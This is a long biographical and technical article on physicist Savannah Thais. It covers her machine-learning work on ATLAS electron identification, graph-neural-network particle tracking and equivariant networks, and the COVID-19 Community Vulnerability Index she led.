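# Savannah Thais: from particle physics to research on measuring and evaluating AI

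## Physics training at Chicago and Yale, and the ATLAS experiment (to 2019)

Savannah Thais is an assistant professor of computer science at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, where she studies how to measure the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how scientists can use AI to measure other things. She trained as an experimental particle physicist and earned her doctorate at Yale in 2019. She then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton and, from 2022, a research post at Columbia University's Data Science Institute. She had moved to Hunter by December 2025. According to her Hunter College faculty page, *Savannah Thais*, her methods for evaluating AI come from her background in particle physics.

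### Collisions, detectors and classifiers

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 17-mile ring-shaped accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. It collides two beams of protons at very high energy, and physicists study the particles that come out. ATLAS, where Thais worked as a doctoral student, is one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors. It is 46 metres long and 25 metres across, and weighs 7,000 tons. Its inner detector, closest to the collision, records the paths of charged particles. A magnetic field bends those paths, and physicists use the curvature to determine a particle's momentum and the sign of its charge. The calorimeters surround the inner detector. They are dense layers, divided into cells, that stop most particles and record the energy they deposit. An outer spectrometer measures muons, which pass through the other layers.

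Thais (2017) explained the experiment's data to people outside the field in *Data Collection and Analysis at the ATLAS Detector*, a poster for a Yale data-science event. The detector registers 40 million events a second at about 1.5 megabytes each, or 60 terabytes a second, and only about one event in a hundred billion contains interesting physics. A fast online filter, the trigger, decides which events to store. Physicists then simulate both the process they want to find and the background, which is everything that resembles it, and design a selection that favours the process over the background. They compare simulation with real data in a control region and correct for the differences before applying the selection to the whole dataset.

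A selection of this kind is a classifier, a function that takes measurements of a particle or event and returns a score, with a threshold for deciding what to keep. Physicists measure its performance by its signal efficiency, which is the share of signal that passes the threshold, and its background rejection, which is one divided by the share of background that passes. If a sample contains 1,000 real electrons and a million background objects that resemble them, a classifier with 80% efficiency and a rejection of 100 keeps 800 electrons and 10,000 background objects. Raising the rejection to 500 at the same efficiency reduces the background to 2,000. Because the background is so much larger than the signal, even a modest-sounding gain in rejection can determine whether a measurement is possible.

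The oldest way to build a classifier is to choose cuts on single quantities by hand. Machine learning instead fits the classifier to examples. Thais (2017) described the usual procedure in *Machine Learning in ATLAS*, a survey talk given in Gwangju, South Korea. The algorithm starts with random parameters and receives simulated particles whose true identities are known. A loss function measures how far the algorithm's guesses are from the truth, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, repeating the cycle until it meets a stopping rule. Physicists must also check for overtraining, in which the algorithm fits its examples too closely and does worse on new ones. A trained classifier can use quantities whose signal and background distributions overlap, non-linear correlations between quantities, and low-level detector readings. Thais also warned in the talk of known modelling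 errors in the simulation. A classifier can learn those errors along with the physics.

### From Chicago to Yale

Thais earned her first degree, in physics and mathematics, from the University of Chicago in 2014. In *Savannah Thais* (2020), an alumni profile for the American Institute of Physics, she recalled that she had "always dreamed of working at the LHC". She got her first research position under Young-Kee Kim, an experimental particle physicist who chaired Chicago's physics department. Her advisers at Yale were Keith Baker and Sarah Demers, whom she credits with supporting her ideas.

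Thais told AIP that she "kind of stumbled into" machine learning during her doctorate. She thanks Michela Paganini, her "academic big sister", for bringing her into discussions of the subject and introducing her to leading people in the field. In her seminar slides *Ethical Data Science for Physicists*, Thais (2022) summed up her doctorate as three pieces of work: an analysis of Higgs bosons that decay to tau leptons, electron identification, and computer vision.

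### A Higgs boson with a companion

ATLAS and its rival CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts how often a Higgs boson is produced in each possible way and how often it decays into each set of products, so physicists test the theory by measuring each rate. Thais's analysis concerned a process written as VH, H→ττ, in which a collision produces a Higgs boson together with a W or Z boson (the V), and the Higgs boson decays into two tau leptons. W and Z bosons carry the weak force, and tau leptons are short-lived, heavy relatives of the electron.

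Taus make this process hard to isolate. A tau decays almost at once, either into hadrons (particles made of quarks) and a neutrino, or into an electron or muon and two neutrinos. The neutrinos carry energy out of the detector unseen, which makes any estimate of the mass of the particle that produced the tau pair less precise. A tau that decays to hadrons also resembles a narrow jet, the spray of particles from a quark or gluon, and the LHC produces jets in enormous numbers. Triggering on two such taus is difficult. ATLAS's earlier *Search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2015) explains that an accompanying W or Z helps because, when it decays to electrons or muons, those particles satisfy the trigger with high efficiency. These events are rare, however, since only a small share of Higgs bosons are produced with a W or Z.

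Most events that pass the selection are still background. A later Yale thesis on the same channel, *Machine Learning for Tau Leptons and the Search for the Associated Production* (2022), divides this background into two kinds. The first is events with a misidentified electron, muon or tau, whose number the thesis estimates from real data. The second is events with two W or Z bosons and no Higgs boson. These pairs are hard to tell from the signal because a Z boson can also decay to two taus, and the missing neutrinos blur the difference between its mass and the Higgs boson's. The thesis uses a neural network trained to separate the signal from these pairs, with the network's score as the final discriminating variable.

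Mariel Pettee, whose doctoral thesis also continued the search, writes that after the LHC's first run ATLAS could establish only that the process occurs at less than 5.6 times the predicted rate, with 95% confidence. Several years after Thais left Yale, the ATLAS Collaboration reported in *Measurement of the VH, H→ττ process with the ATLAS detector* (2023) an excess of 4.2 standard deviations over the expected background. By the field's convention, that counts as evidence, while a claim of observation requires five standard deviations. The measured rate was 1.28 times the prediction, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of roughly 0.3 and 0.2, which is consistent with the Standard Model. The analysis used the full data from the second run, some of which ATLAS collected while Thais was a student.

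### Identifying electrons

Members of ATLAS also do technical work for the experiment as a whole, and Thais's "service task" was to build an algorithm that identifies electrons. She told AIP that she enjoyed this much more than the physics analysis, and that it showed her which area she wanted to work in. The two jobs were connected, because physicists detect the W and Z bosons in her Higgs channel partly through electrons.

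An electron leaves a track in the inner detector and a compact shower of energy in the electromagnetic calorimeter, which stops electrons and photons. Reconstruction software matches tracks to showers to produce a list of electron candidates, most of which are false. In the simulated sample that ATLAS later assembled for *Electron Identification with a Convolutional Neural Network in the ATLAS Experiment* (2023), about 65% of the candidates were charged hadrons and about 17% were genuine electrons from the main collision. Some of the rest were real electrons that did not come directly from the main collision, such as those produced when a photon turns into an electron and a positron inside the detector.

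The standard method starts from quantities that physicists designed. One is the ratio of energy in the hadronic calorimeter to energy in the electromagnetic calorimeter, which is usually low for electrons because they seldom reach the hadronic calorimeter further out. Another, R_η, is the energy in a block of 3×7 cells around the centre of the shower divided by the energy in a block of 7×7. It is near one for narrow electron showers and lower for broad hadronic ones. For each quantity, physicists work out how probable a given value is for an electron and for background. They multiply these probabilities to get a likelihood for signal, L_S, and one for background, L_B, then combine the two into a score such as L_S / (L_S + L_B).

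Multiplying in this way treats the quantities as independent, which they are not. The method still works well enough that ATLAS has relied on it since 2012, but selecting a purer sample of electrons means rejecting more genuine ones. According to *Electron efficiency in LHC Run-2 with the ATLAS experiment* (2024), the strictest setting can keep as few as 70% of genuine electrons below 50 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy), compared with more than 88% above 80 GeV.

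Thais proposed using the calorimeter cells directly instead of hand-designed quantities. In her 2019 talk *Imaging Electrons in ATLAS*, she described building an image of each electron, with calorimeter cells as pixels, and passing it to a convolutional neural network. She had listed the project as "my work!" in the Gwangju survey two years before. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and training determines which patterns the filters respond to. A second stage condenses their output, and ordinary network layers turn the result into a score. Paganini explored the same approach and justified it in her thesis, *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019), on the grounds that the hand-designed quantities are a tiny subset of the functions of the cells that such a network can compute. Thais reported improved identification and calibration, though the abstract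 of her talk gives no figures.

In *Learning to Identify Electrons*, a study independent of ATLAS, Collado, Howard and colleagues (2020) simulated 107,000 electrons and as many jets in a simplified version of the detector. They trained one network on seven standard quantities and another on images from both calorimeters. They compared the networks by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a network scores a random electron above a random jet. The network using the standard quantities scored 0.945 and the one using images scored 0.972, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by about half, from 5.5% to 2.8%. Adding the seven quantities to the image network raised its score only to 0.973, which suggests that it had already extracted the information they contain.

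Collado and colleagues nonetheless advised against replacing the physicists' quantities with the network. Its decisions are hard to interpret, and with so many raw inputs they thought it nearly impossible to validate each one and state the systematic uncertainty. Instead, they used the network to guide a search through a large family of physically meaningful quantities for ones that reproduced its decisions, and found two that nearly closed the gap. Thais had raised a similar question in Gwangju, where she showed work by others on jets. In that work, researchers restricted their sample so that the known variables could no longer distinguish the jets. The network still could, so it must have learned something beyond those variables.

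### What ATLAS did with the idea

ATLAS first replaced the likelihood calculation with a deep neural network that uses mostly the same designed quantities but accounts for their correlations. In simulation, this change alone improved background rejection by a factor of 1.7 to 5.5. *Electron Identification with a Convolutional Neural Network in the ATLAS Experiment* describes a later network that combines calorimeter images with the designed quantities and up to five nearby tracks. The collaboration used 183 million simulated candidates for this work. The network returns a probability for each of six classes, and physicists can weight the classes according to which background most affects their analysis. At the same efficiency as the loosest likelihood setting, it rejected charged hadrons 5 to 8 times better than the likelihood method.

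Images account for only part of that factor. They helped most against hadrons at low energy, while the extra tracks mattered more against electrons from photons and from heavy quarks. The collaboration also found the designed quantities crucial for training the network well, a less favorable result for images than the one from the simplified detector. The note appeared under the whole collaboration's name, more than three years after Thais had finished at Yale. It is good evidence that ATLAS thought the approach worth pursuing, but it doesn't show how much of her own design survived.

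Pascual Dias (2024), in *Improving the search for new physics and the identification of electrons*, found that the image-based network, when trained on simulation, lost some of its ability to reject the largest background once it was applied to recorded collisions. Adding examples from the recorded data to the training restored it. Franco (2025), who was developing a comparable network for photons, also called the calibration between data and simulation difficult. In the Gwangju talk, Thais had presented a general way to reduce this kind of problem. A second network is trained to predict a nuisance variable, such as the number of overlapping collisions, from the classifier's output, and the classifier is penalised when the prediction succeeds. The classifier loses some accuracy but becomes less sensitive to the nuisance variable, and in the study she showed, the final significance of the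 measurement increased.

Neural networks have meanwhile become routine elsewhere in ATLAS. One in the trigger software takes as input the energy in about a hundred concentric rings around the calorimeter cell with the most energy, a format halfway between a designed quantity and an image. It runs slightly slower than the cuts it replaced, but it discards so many false candidates early that it halved the computing demand of the single-electron triggers, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). The tau trigger has used three network designs since 2022, according to *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026). The latest is a graph neural network, the type of model that Thais took up at Princeton.

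### NeurIPS, 2017

In December 2017, a few weeks after the Gwangju talk, Thais went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Long Beach, California, to look for techniques to use on electrons. There she heard the AI researcher Kate Crawford speak about bias in algorithms, according to *A physicists’ guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a May 2024 article in Symmetry magazine. Crawford described a new study of facial-recognition software by Joy Buolamwini, then a master's student. The software had been trained mostly on photographs of white people, the majority of them men, and it misclassified women of colour more often than white men. "I didn't even know about it before," Thais told Symmetry.

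A physicist could recognise this mechanism, in which a classifier does worst where it has the fewest training examples. ATLAS later saw a mild case of it in its own electron-identification network, which did no better than the old likelihood method at rejecting low-energy electrons from photons, the class with the fewest examples in that energy range. Thais draws the connection herself, calling establishing how a model performs across the whole range of its inputs "both a scientific and an ethical question". The consequences are different in face recognition, where a misidentification can lead to an arrest rather than add to the background of a measurement.

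Symmetry presents the talk as a turning point. In Thais's account to AIP four years earlier, which does not mention Crawford, the change was more gradual. As she became more involved in machine learning, she saw more of how people can misuse it and the harm it can do to communities. She published her case for AI ethics in physics in 2020, in the essay *Physicists Must Engage with AI Ethics, Now*. She stayed in physics in the meantime, going to Princeton after her doctorate to write reconstruction software for the next version of the collider.

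## Particle tracking at Princeton and the tests of symmetry that followed (2020 to 2023)

Thais started at Princeton in 2019, according to *Savannah J. Thais*, her entry in INSPIRE, the field's literature database. On 12 September 2019 she presented her plans at a retreat of IRIS-HEP, an institute that develops software for particle physics, according to the list of talks on *Accelerated GNN Tracking*, IRIS-HEP's page for the project she joined. Her post was at the Princeton Institute for Computational Science and Engineering. Princeton University's staff list, *Current Group Members*, gives her title as Associate Research Scholar and places her with the physicist Isobel Ojalvo in the group of Peter Elmer, whom she described to AIP as her boss. The move took her from ATLAS to CMS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector. USCMS, the American part of the CMS collaboration, lists her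 project with Ojalvo on faster track reconstruction as running from September 2020 to September 2022.

### Why tracking becomes expensive

A charged particle crossing the inner detector leaves a small signal, called a hit, in each layer of sensors. Tracking means working out which hits came from the same particle. The standard method, the combinatorial Kalman filter, starts from a few hits near the beam and extrapolates the path to the next layer. It then looks for hits close to the predicted position and corrects the path with each one it adds. If several hits fit, it follows each possibility.

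The number of possibilities grows quickly in a crowded detector. Physicists expect about 200 overlapping collisions at a time at the High-Luminosity LHC, the planned upgrade of the collider. The running time of current algorithms rises faster than the square of the number of hits, so five times as many hits would take more than 25 times as long. Duarte and Vlimant (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Particle Tracking and Reconstruction*, cite projections in which reconstruction takes 60% of CMS's processor time after the upgrade, and tracking is the largest part of that. Single processor cores are also improving more slowly than they used to, which favours methods that run many small operations in parallel.

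### From hits to tracks

The Princeton group's method represents tracking data as a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. Each hit becomes a node, and each plausible segment of a particle's path becomes an edge. A graph neural network scores each edge as real or false, and another algorithm joins the edges scored as real into tracks.

Suppose two particles cross three layers of sensors, and describe each hit by its angle around the beam. One particle leaves hits at 10°, 12° and 14°, and the other at 15°, 14° and 13°. Linking every hit to every hit in the next layer gives eight edges. A geometric rule that forbids steps of more than 2.5° removes two. The remaining six are the four real segments and two false ones, from 12° to 13° and from 14° to 14°. The graph's efficiency, the share of all real segments that it contains, is 100%. Its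 purity, the share of its edges that are real, is 67%.

The two false edges look perfectly reasonable on their own. They are even straighter than the real segment from 12° to 14°. The network can reject them only by using the neighbouring edges, and it does so in three steps:

m_ij = φ₁(x_i, x_j, a_ij)

x_i′ = φ₂(x_i, Σ_j m_ij)

w_ij = φ₃(x_i′, x_j′, m_ij)

x_i holds the coordinates of hit i, a_ij holds the differences between two linked hits, and each φ is a small neural network. The first step computes a "message" for each edge, the second adds up the messages arriving at each hit and updates that hit, and the third gives each edge a score w_ij between 0 and 1. In the example, the hit at 12° receives a message from a segment that moved by +2°. Another step of +2° continues that path, but a step of +1° to the hit at 13° does not, and the network is trained on simulated events to give the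 edge that continues the path a higher score. If only the four real edges pass the threshold, they form two separate chains, the two tracks. If one false edge also passes, it joins all six hits into a single group.

In *Charged particle tracking via edge-classifying interaction networks* (2021), Gage DeZoort, Thais and colleagues tested this method on TrackML, a public set of simulated events with an average of 200 overlapping collisions each. DeZoort was then a doctoral student at Princeton, and the other authors were Javier Duarte, Vesal Razavimaleki, Markus Atkinson, Ojalvo, Mark Neubauer and Elmer. The team used only the pixel detector, the innermost part of the simulated tracker, which records about 57,000 hits per event. Their model was an interaction network, a design earlier researchers had used to predict how physical objects affect one another. It had 6,448 adjustable parameters,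 far fewer than previous graph networks for tracking.

For particles with a transverse momentum (momentum perpendicular to the beam) above 1 GeV, simple geometric rules produced graphs that contained about 99% of the real segments, but only about 4% of the edges were real. Allowing edges only between sensor modules that had produced real segments in separate data raised that share to about 10%. On one unseen event built with the geometric rules, the network misclassified 98 of 95,160 edges, an accuracy of 99.9%. Rejecting every edge would already give about 96%, which makes that accuracy less impressive, but 98 errors are still few compared with the roughly 3,800 real segments that the 4% share implies for that event.

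The group then compared two ways of joining edges into tracks. Union-find gathers all the hits that surviving edges connect, while DBSCAN also uses the hits' positions to look for dense clusters. DBSCAN found more of the particles. Under a common LHC criterion, which requires more than 75% of a track's hits to come from one particle, 2.8% of its tracks were fakes, compared with 4.7% for union-find. Union-find was more precise when the group required a track to contain all of a particle's hits and no others, with 9.1% fakes compared with 12.4% for DBSCAN.

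All these results depend on a filter that no experiment could apply, because it uses the simulation's own record of which particle made which hit. Before building a graph, DeZoort and colleagues used this record to remove noise, repeated hits in a layer and every hit from a particle below the momentum threshold. At a threshold of 1 GeV, this left about 5,300 of the 57,000 hits. They call the filter idealised and make replacing it a goal for later work. Networks trained at one threshold performed fairly well at others, so it may be possible to train on simple events and apply the network to crowded ones. Crowded events take a lot of computation, though. At a threshold of 0.5 GeV, the average graph had 2.5 million edges, and a single pass through the network took 437 milliseconds on a 12-core processor and 45 on a graphics processor, not counting the time to build the graph.

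### Tracking in microseconds

Those times may be acceptable for processing stored data, but they are far too long for the first stage of the trigger, which has to filter events as they happen and permanently discards the ones it rejects. The upgraded CMS design allows 4 microseconds for finding tracks at this stage, with 2.22 million events arriving each second.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An ordinary processor works through a sequence of instructions, whereas an FPGA can run many of a network's multiplications at once, each on its own circuits. The chip has a fixed number of circuits, so a larger graph soon uses them all or must have some of its calculations run later.

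In *Accelerated Charged Particle Tracking with Graph Neural Networks on FPGAs* (2020), Heintz, Razavimaleki and colleagues, including Thais, tried two approaches. The first divided the work between an ordinary processor and an FPGA, and was about ten times slower than the processor alone. The second used hls4ml, a tool that translates neural networks into FPGA circuits, and had an expected delay of 0.65 to 1 microsecond on graphs of up to 28 hits and 37 edges.

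A team of 15, including all eight people who wrote the interaction-network study, then extended hls4ml to translate graph networks automatically. *Graph Neural Networks for Charged Particle Tracking on FPGAs* (Elabd, Razavimaleki et al., 2021) credits Thais with input and supervision. The network had only 528 parameters. The faster of the team's two designs processed 28 hits and 56 edges in about 0.3 microseconds and could accept a new graph every 5 nanoseconds, but it used almost all of the chip's dedicated multiplier units. Using each multiplier for eight operations in turn reduced that to 22% and increased the delay to only about 0.4 microseconds. The other design shares circuits more heavily to handle larger graphs. It took at least 2.4 microseconds to process 448 hits and 896 edges, compared with about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

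These delays are estimates from chip-design software. The fast design is also too small for the task the team set. Even after dividing each event into 16 sectors and keeping only particles above 2 GeV, the team had to allow for 113 hits and 196 edges per sector, about four times what the fast design could hold. Cutting the largest sectors down to that size lowered the AUC from 99.9% to about 95%. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well the model ranks real edges above false ones. A working trigger would also have to build the graphs, assemble the tracks and fit them, none of which the FPGA design did.

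### Building in a symmetry

When hardware is this limited, smaller networks are useful, and one way to make a network smaller is to build in known physics. Collisions have no preferred direction around the beam. Rotating a whole event about the beamline rotates its tracks too, and the same hits still belong to the same tracks. An ordinary network has to learn this symmetry from examples.

A function φ is equivariant under a group G of transformations if

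φ(T_g(x)) = S_g(φ(x)) for every g in G,

where T_g transforms the input and S_g transforms the output in the matching way. For rotations, this means that rotating the event and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then rotating its output. If the output is a score that should not change at all, S_g does nothing, and the function is called invariant.

Thais pursued this idea with Daniel Murnane of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of her nine co-authors on a 2022 review of graph neural networks in particle physics. They mentored students through IRIS-HEP's fellowship programme. According to IRIS-HEP, Sofia Graziano began a project on symmetric graph networks for tracking in the summer of 2021, and Ameya Thete, then an undergraduate at BITS Pilani in Goa, took up rotational symmetry the next summer and later began a doctorate in physics. Thete's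 fellowship produced EuclidNet. *Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Charged Particle Tracking* (Murnane, Thais and Thete, 2023) describes it as the first rotation-equivariant graph network for tracking.

EuclidNet separates each hit's coordinate along the beam, which a rotation about the beam leaves alone, from its position in the plane across the beam, a vector v_i. The vectors enter the messages only through the squared distance |v_i − v_j|² and the dot product v_i · v_j, and rotation changes neither. Each layer of the network then updates the vectors:

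v_i′ = v_i + c Σ_j φ(m_ij)(v_i − v_j)

Here c is a constant that sets the size of the update. If the event rotates, every difference v_i − v_j rotates with it while the weights φ(m_ij) stay the same, so the updated vector rotates too. This holds whatever parameters training produces. Murnane and colleagues checked this numerically and found a deviation below one part in a hundred million.

They compared EuclidNet with the interaction network on TrackML at three sizes, averaging over five runs:

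| Hidden units per layer | Network | Parameters | AUC | Purity after classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | EuclidNet | 967 | 0.9913 ± 0.004 | 0.796 |
| 8 | Interaction network | 1,432 | 0.9849 ± 0.006 | 0.732 |
| 16 | EuclidNet | 2,580 | 0.9932 ± 0.003 | 0.819 |
| 16 | Interaction network | 4,392 | 0.9932 ± 0.004 | 0.817 |
| 32 | EuclidNet | 4,448 | 0.9941 ± 0.003 | 0.926 |
| 32 | Interaction network | 6,448 | 0.9978 ± 0.003 | 0.995 |

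EuclidNet performed better at the smallest size and worse at the largest. The AUC ranges overlap at every size, so the averages make the ranking look more certain than it is, although the difference in purity at the largest size is substantial. The comparison also covers only edge scores, and Thete (2022) notes in *Equivariant GNNs for Charged Particle Tracking* that the study did not build tracks.

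Murnane and colleagues suspect that the symmetry is only approximate. The detector consists of separate sensor segments, and its magnetic field is uneven, so a rotated event is not quite equivalent to the original. A large unconstrained network can learn both the approximate symmetry and the departures from it, while EuclidNet can't represent the departures. To test this, they trained both networks on rotated copies of the data and evaluated them at other angles. The performance of both held steady, so the interaction network had apparently learned the symmetry without having it built in. This is perhaps unsurprising, because simulated particles already fly out at every angle around the beam. They acknowledge that the experiment did not settle why the unconstrained network did better at the largest size.

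### Whether equivariance pays

Thais, by then at Columbia, and Murnane next examined the broader case for equivariant networks in a workshop paper, *Equivariance Is Not All You Need* (2023). They looked for the claimed benefits in two tasks, particle tracking and distinguishing top-quark jets from ordinary jets. The relevant symmetry in the second task is that of special relativity, which covers rotations and changes to a frame of reference moving at constant speed. The paper is mostly a reanalysis. Five of its six tables reuse published results, and the other gives the running times of the two tracking networks.

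Equivariant networks varied in accuracy. The two best jet classifiers, PELICAN and LorentzNet, were equivariant, but so was the worst, LGN. LGN's accuracy also fell to 70% of its original value in the fastest-moving frame, which its designers attributed to limited numerical precision. A plain network trained on examples from many moving frames performed about as well.

To compare the networks' economy, Thais and Murnane used the measure

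1 / [(1 − AUC) × number of parameters],

which is higher for a network that makes few ranking errors with few parameters. At the smallest size, EuclidNet scores 1 / (0.0087 × 967), or about 0.119, and the interaction network scores 1 / (0.0151 × 1,432), or about 0.046. EuclidNet is therefore about 2.6 times as economical. At the largest size the order reverses, with 0.038 for EuclidNet and 0.070 for the interaction network. That reversal deserves little weight, because the interaction network's AUC is 0.0022 below a perfect score with a stated uncertainty of 0.003, and dividing by so small and uncertain a number can give almost anything. Among the jet classifiers, the most economical by far was a linear model of about 1,000 parameters that used quantities designed by physicists, much like those in ATLAS's electron identification.

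The best evidence for equivariance came from models trained on small sets of jet data. With 0.5% of the training data, the equivariant LorentzNet reached 93.2% accuracy and a background rejection of 562, compared with 91.3% and 199 for ParticleNet, which is not equivariant. With 5% of the data, the accuracies were closer, at 93.7% and 93.1%. The two models also differ in other ways, so equivariance may not explain the whole gap. Thais and Murnane point to a clearer case in molecular physics, where researchers compared equivariant and non-equivariant versions of the same model and could attribute the reduced need for data to equivariance.

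A small parameter count is a poor guide to running time, which is what matters in a trigger. LorentzNet has fewer than half as many parameters as ParticleNet but took three times as long on a CPU. Speed also varied with the hardware. In the tracking comparison, EuclidNet and the interaction network took about the same time per batch on a CPU (4.9 and 4.7 milliseconds), but on a GPU EuclidNet took 0.15 milliseconds and the interaction network took 0.40.

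Thais and Murnane limit their conclusions to particle physics and warn that these may not hold in chemistry and biology. They ask researchers who propose an equivariant model to test it against a version that lacks only the symmetry. The published test of this kind for LorentzNet did not fully meet this standard, because the two versions also differed in other small details. They also recommend models that favour a symmetry without strictly enforcing it. They had already helped build one for jets, and its best-performing versions all mixed equivariant and unconstrained parts.

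### Tracking without edge scores

Thais and DeZoort were looking for alternatives to edge classification as early as March 2021, when they posted a study of "one-shot" tracking. IRIS-HEP describes such networks as turning raw hits into track candidates with fitted properties in a single pass. The networks are trained to predict the tracks themselves, rather than an intermediate step as in edge classification.

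DeZoort and Kilian Lieret, also at Princeton, developed another approach called object condensation. The network learns to place hits from the same particle close together in an abstract space, and a clustering algorithm then picks out the groups. DeZoort and Lieret acknowledge contributions from Thais in *Object Condensation Tracking* (2023). Their first version added object condensation after edge classification. DeZoort reports that by December 2023 their pipeline learned how to construct its graph and no longer classified edges explicitly.

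Equivariance has remained part of this research. In October 2025 another group published a track finder that uses an equivariant graph network to process all the data from an event at once. It combines data from several types of detector without being tailored to any one of them. The journal version of the EuclidNet study appeared in 2026, three years after Thais and her co-authors first posted it.

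## Pandemic data work and the case for AI ethics in physics (2020 to 2022)

Six months after arriving at Princeton, Thais began a second line of work that used public data about people rather than simulated collisions. In March 2020, Elmer and a few other physicists started Science Responds, a network to help researchers outside medicine contribute to the COVID-19 response. Thais told AIP that Elmer approached her and several colleagues about forming it. Symmetry's *Physicists crowdsource pandemic problem-solving* lists her among the first to join, while its follow-up, *Physicists curate list of COVID-19 projects to join*, calls her a co-founder. She already had a side project that used machine learning to study opioid abuse in Appalachia.

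By July the network had a core of about 20 scientists and more than 200 participants, according to Physics Today's *Stuck at home, physicists pivot to combat COVID-19* (2020). It mostly matched volunteers with existing projects. When Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, wanted advice on running a large distributed project, Christopher Tunnell of Rice University sent a document on how the XENON dark-matter experiment organises its work. Thais told Symmetry that the group wanted to avoid "amateur epidemiology". She argued that physicists lacked the expertise to build epidemic models from scratch and could do more good by lending their computing and statistics skills to people with that expertise.

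### An index of need by county

Thais's own project addressed the needs the pandemic created rather than the spread of the virus. She assembled a team, largely through pandemic hackathons, and on 17 May 2020 they launched an online dashboard that became the COVID-19 Community Vulnerability Index. According to Columbia University's Data Science Institute, she founded the non-profit Community Insight and Impact that same year, with the index as its first project. The team designed the index mainly for non-profits allocating limited resources, but also for policymakers and health-care providers. Infection rates alone can mislead these users, because a county with more diabetes or obesity may have more hospitalisations than another with the same infection rate.

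In 2021 the dashboard offered eight measures for each US county, according to JOGL's *Community Vulnerability Index*, the team's page on a platform for open research projects. They covered severe illness, economic harm, overwhelmed health care, mobile health services, food, mental health services, community connectedness and access to information. Each measure is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

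Each x gives the county's position on one variable, such as the share of adults who smoke. The team ranked all US counties on that variable and mapped the ranks onto a bell curve, which makes percentages, dollars and death rates comparable. They took the weights, w, from published research and scaled the final result from 0 to 100. Because the inputs depend on rank, a score only compares counties with one another. If every county lost a tenth of its income, the income variable would not change. The index can therefore help divide a fixed budget, but not set its size.

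Thais, Leibowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying At-Risk Communities and Key Vulnerability Indicators in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, explained how they built three of the measures and tested each one against an outcome:

| Measure | Main variables and weights | Outcome for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | Diabetes, obesity, heart-disease deaths, hypertension deaths, adults aged 65 or over (4 each); chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (3); smoking, COVID-19 cases (1 each) | COVID-19 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, March 2020 to April 2021 |
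| Economic harm | Poverty, income, education, unemployment, people outside the labour force, part-time work, self-employment, jobs in leisure and hospitality (equal weights) | New unemployment claims per 100 people in the labour force, January to November 2020 |
| Need for mobile health services | Primary-care doctors, hospitals (−3 each); rural population (3); no car, no health insurance, limited English (2 each); commuting by public transport (−2) | Hospitals per 100,000 people |

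COVID-19 cases account for only 1 of the 25 weighting points in the first measure. The team kept this weight low because tests were scarce early in the pandemic, so case counts did not correspond directly to hospital admissions.

### Checking the index against outcomes

The outcomes in the table are proxies for something the team could not measure directly. For each outcome, the team used XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, to pick the most useful variables from the whole dataset, and dropped those that nearly duplicated others. They trained one neural network on the original variables and another on the selected ones, and compared the networks' errors on the 20% of counties they had held back. Finally, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to see which variables had influenced the networks most.

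The selected variables gave smaller errors than the original ones for severe illness and economic harm. Only two of the original variables for severe illness, case rate and diabetes, were selected, and the team considered giving case rate more weight. The most influential variable was the share of pupils enrolled in free or reduced-price school lunches, which the team had not originally included.

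*Can past variants of SARS-CoV-2 predict the impact of future variants?* argues that a ranking of important features is hard to interpret without evidence that the model predicts well. Thais and her team checked this against a baseline that always guesses the average. For severe illness the check was limited, because the hospital data covered only 527 counties in Florida, Georgia, Tennessee, Virginia and Wisconsin, and a random split put counties from the same states in both the training and test sets. The result is weak evidence of how the model would do in California or New York. The team acknowledged the narrow geography and planned to add more states before making final changes. The hospital figures also combine 13 months of data, although *Unraveling the dynamic importance of county-level features in trajectory of COVID-19*, which examined 2,787 counties, found that the importance of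 features changed between stages of the pandemic.

The proxy for mobile health services is the weakest of the three. It counts hospitals, while the measure is supposed to capture how hard it is for people to reach care, and the team called it the furthest removed from its target. The most influential variable was the number of COVID-19 deaths, which was higher where there were fewer hospitals per person. Thais and her colleagues found this plausible, since places with fewer health resources tend to have poorer health. But deaths were a raw count, so closely tied to population that the team removed population from the inputs as redundant. A populous county will have more deaths, and it may also have larger hospitals and so fewer of them per person. That could produce the same pattern even if hospitals had no effect on deaths. The team left deaths out of future versions for a different reason,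 which was that local public-health policy influences them.

### Predictors and causes

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. School lunch enrolment, for example, does not cause hospital admissions, and something else presumably drives both enrolment and illness. If a county abolished its lunch programme, enrolment would drop to zero and the model might predict fewer admissions, although the families concerned would be worse off.

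Thais and her colleagues first suspected that lunch enrolment was a proxy for poverty. They added the poverty rate, unemployment and child poverty to the model one at a time, and none reduced the error. They concluded that enrolment also captures food insecurity, which other research links to chronic disease. Their test suggests that enrolment contains information missing from the standard poverty figures, but it does not show that this information concerns food insecurity. Families somewhat above the poverty line also qualify for the programme, so enrolment may simply be a broader measure of low income.

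This hardly matters for the index's original purpose, since a charity deciding where to send help only needs a good predictor of where people are likely to fall ill. But a government deciding what to change needs to know what effect the change would have. The team recognised this difference and set aside some of the algorithm's results. They rejected air pollution as a predictor of economic harm because they could find no plausible causal link. Counties with more self-employment had fewer unemployment claims, but the team suspected that many self-employed people had received other aid, which is not included in those claims. They recommended giving self-employment more weight anyway, because other studies showed that the pandemic had hit this group hard.

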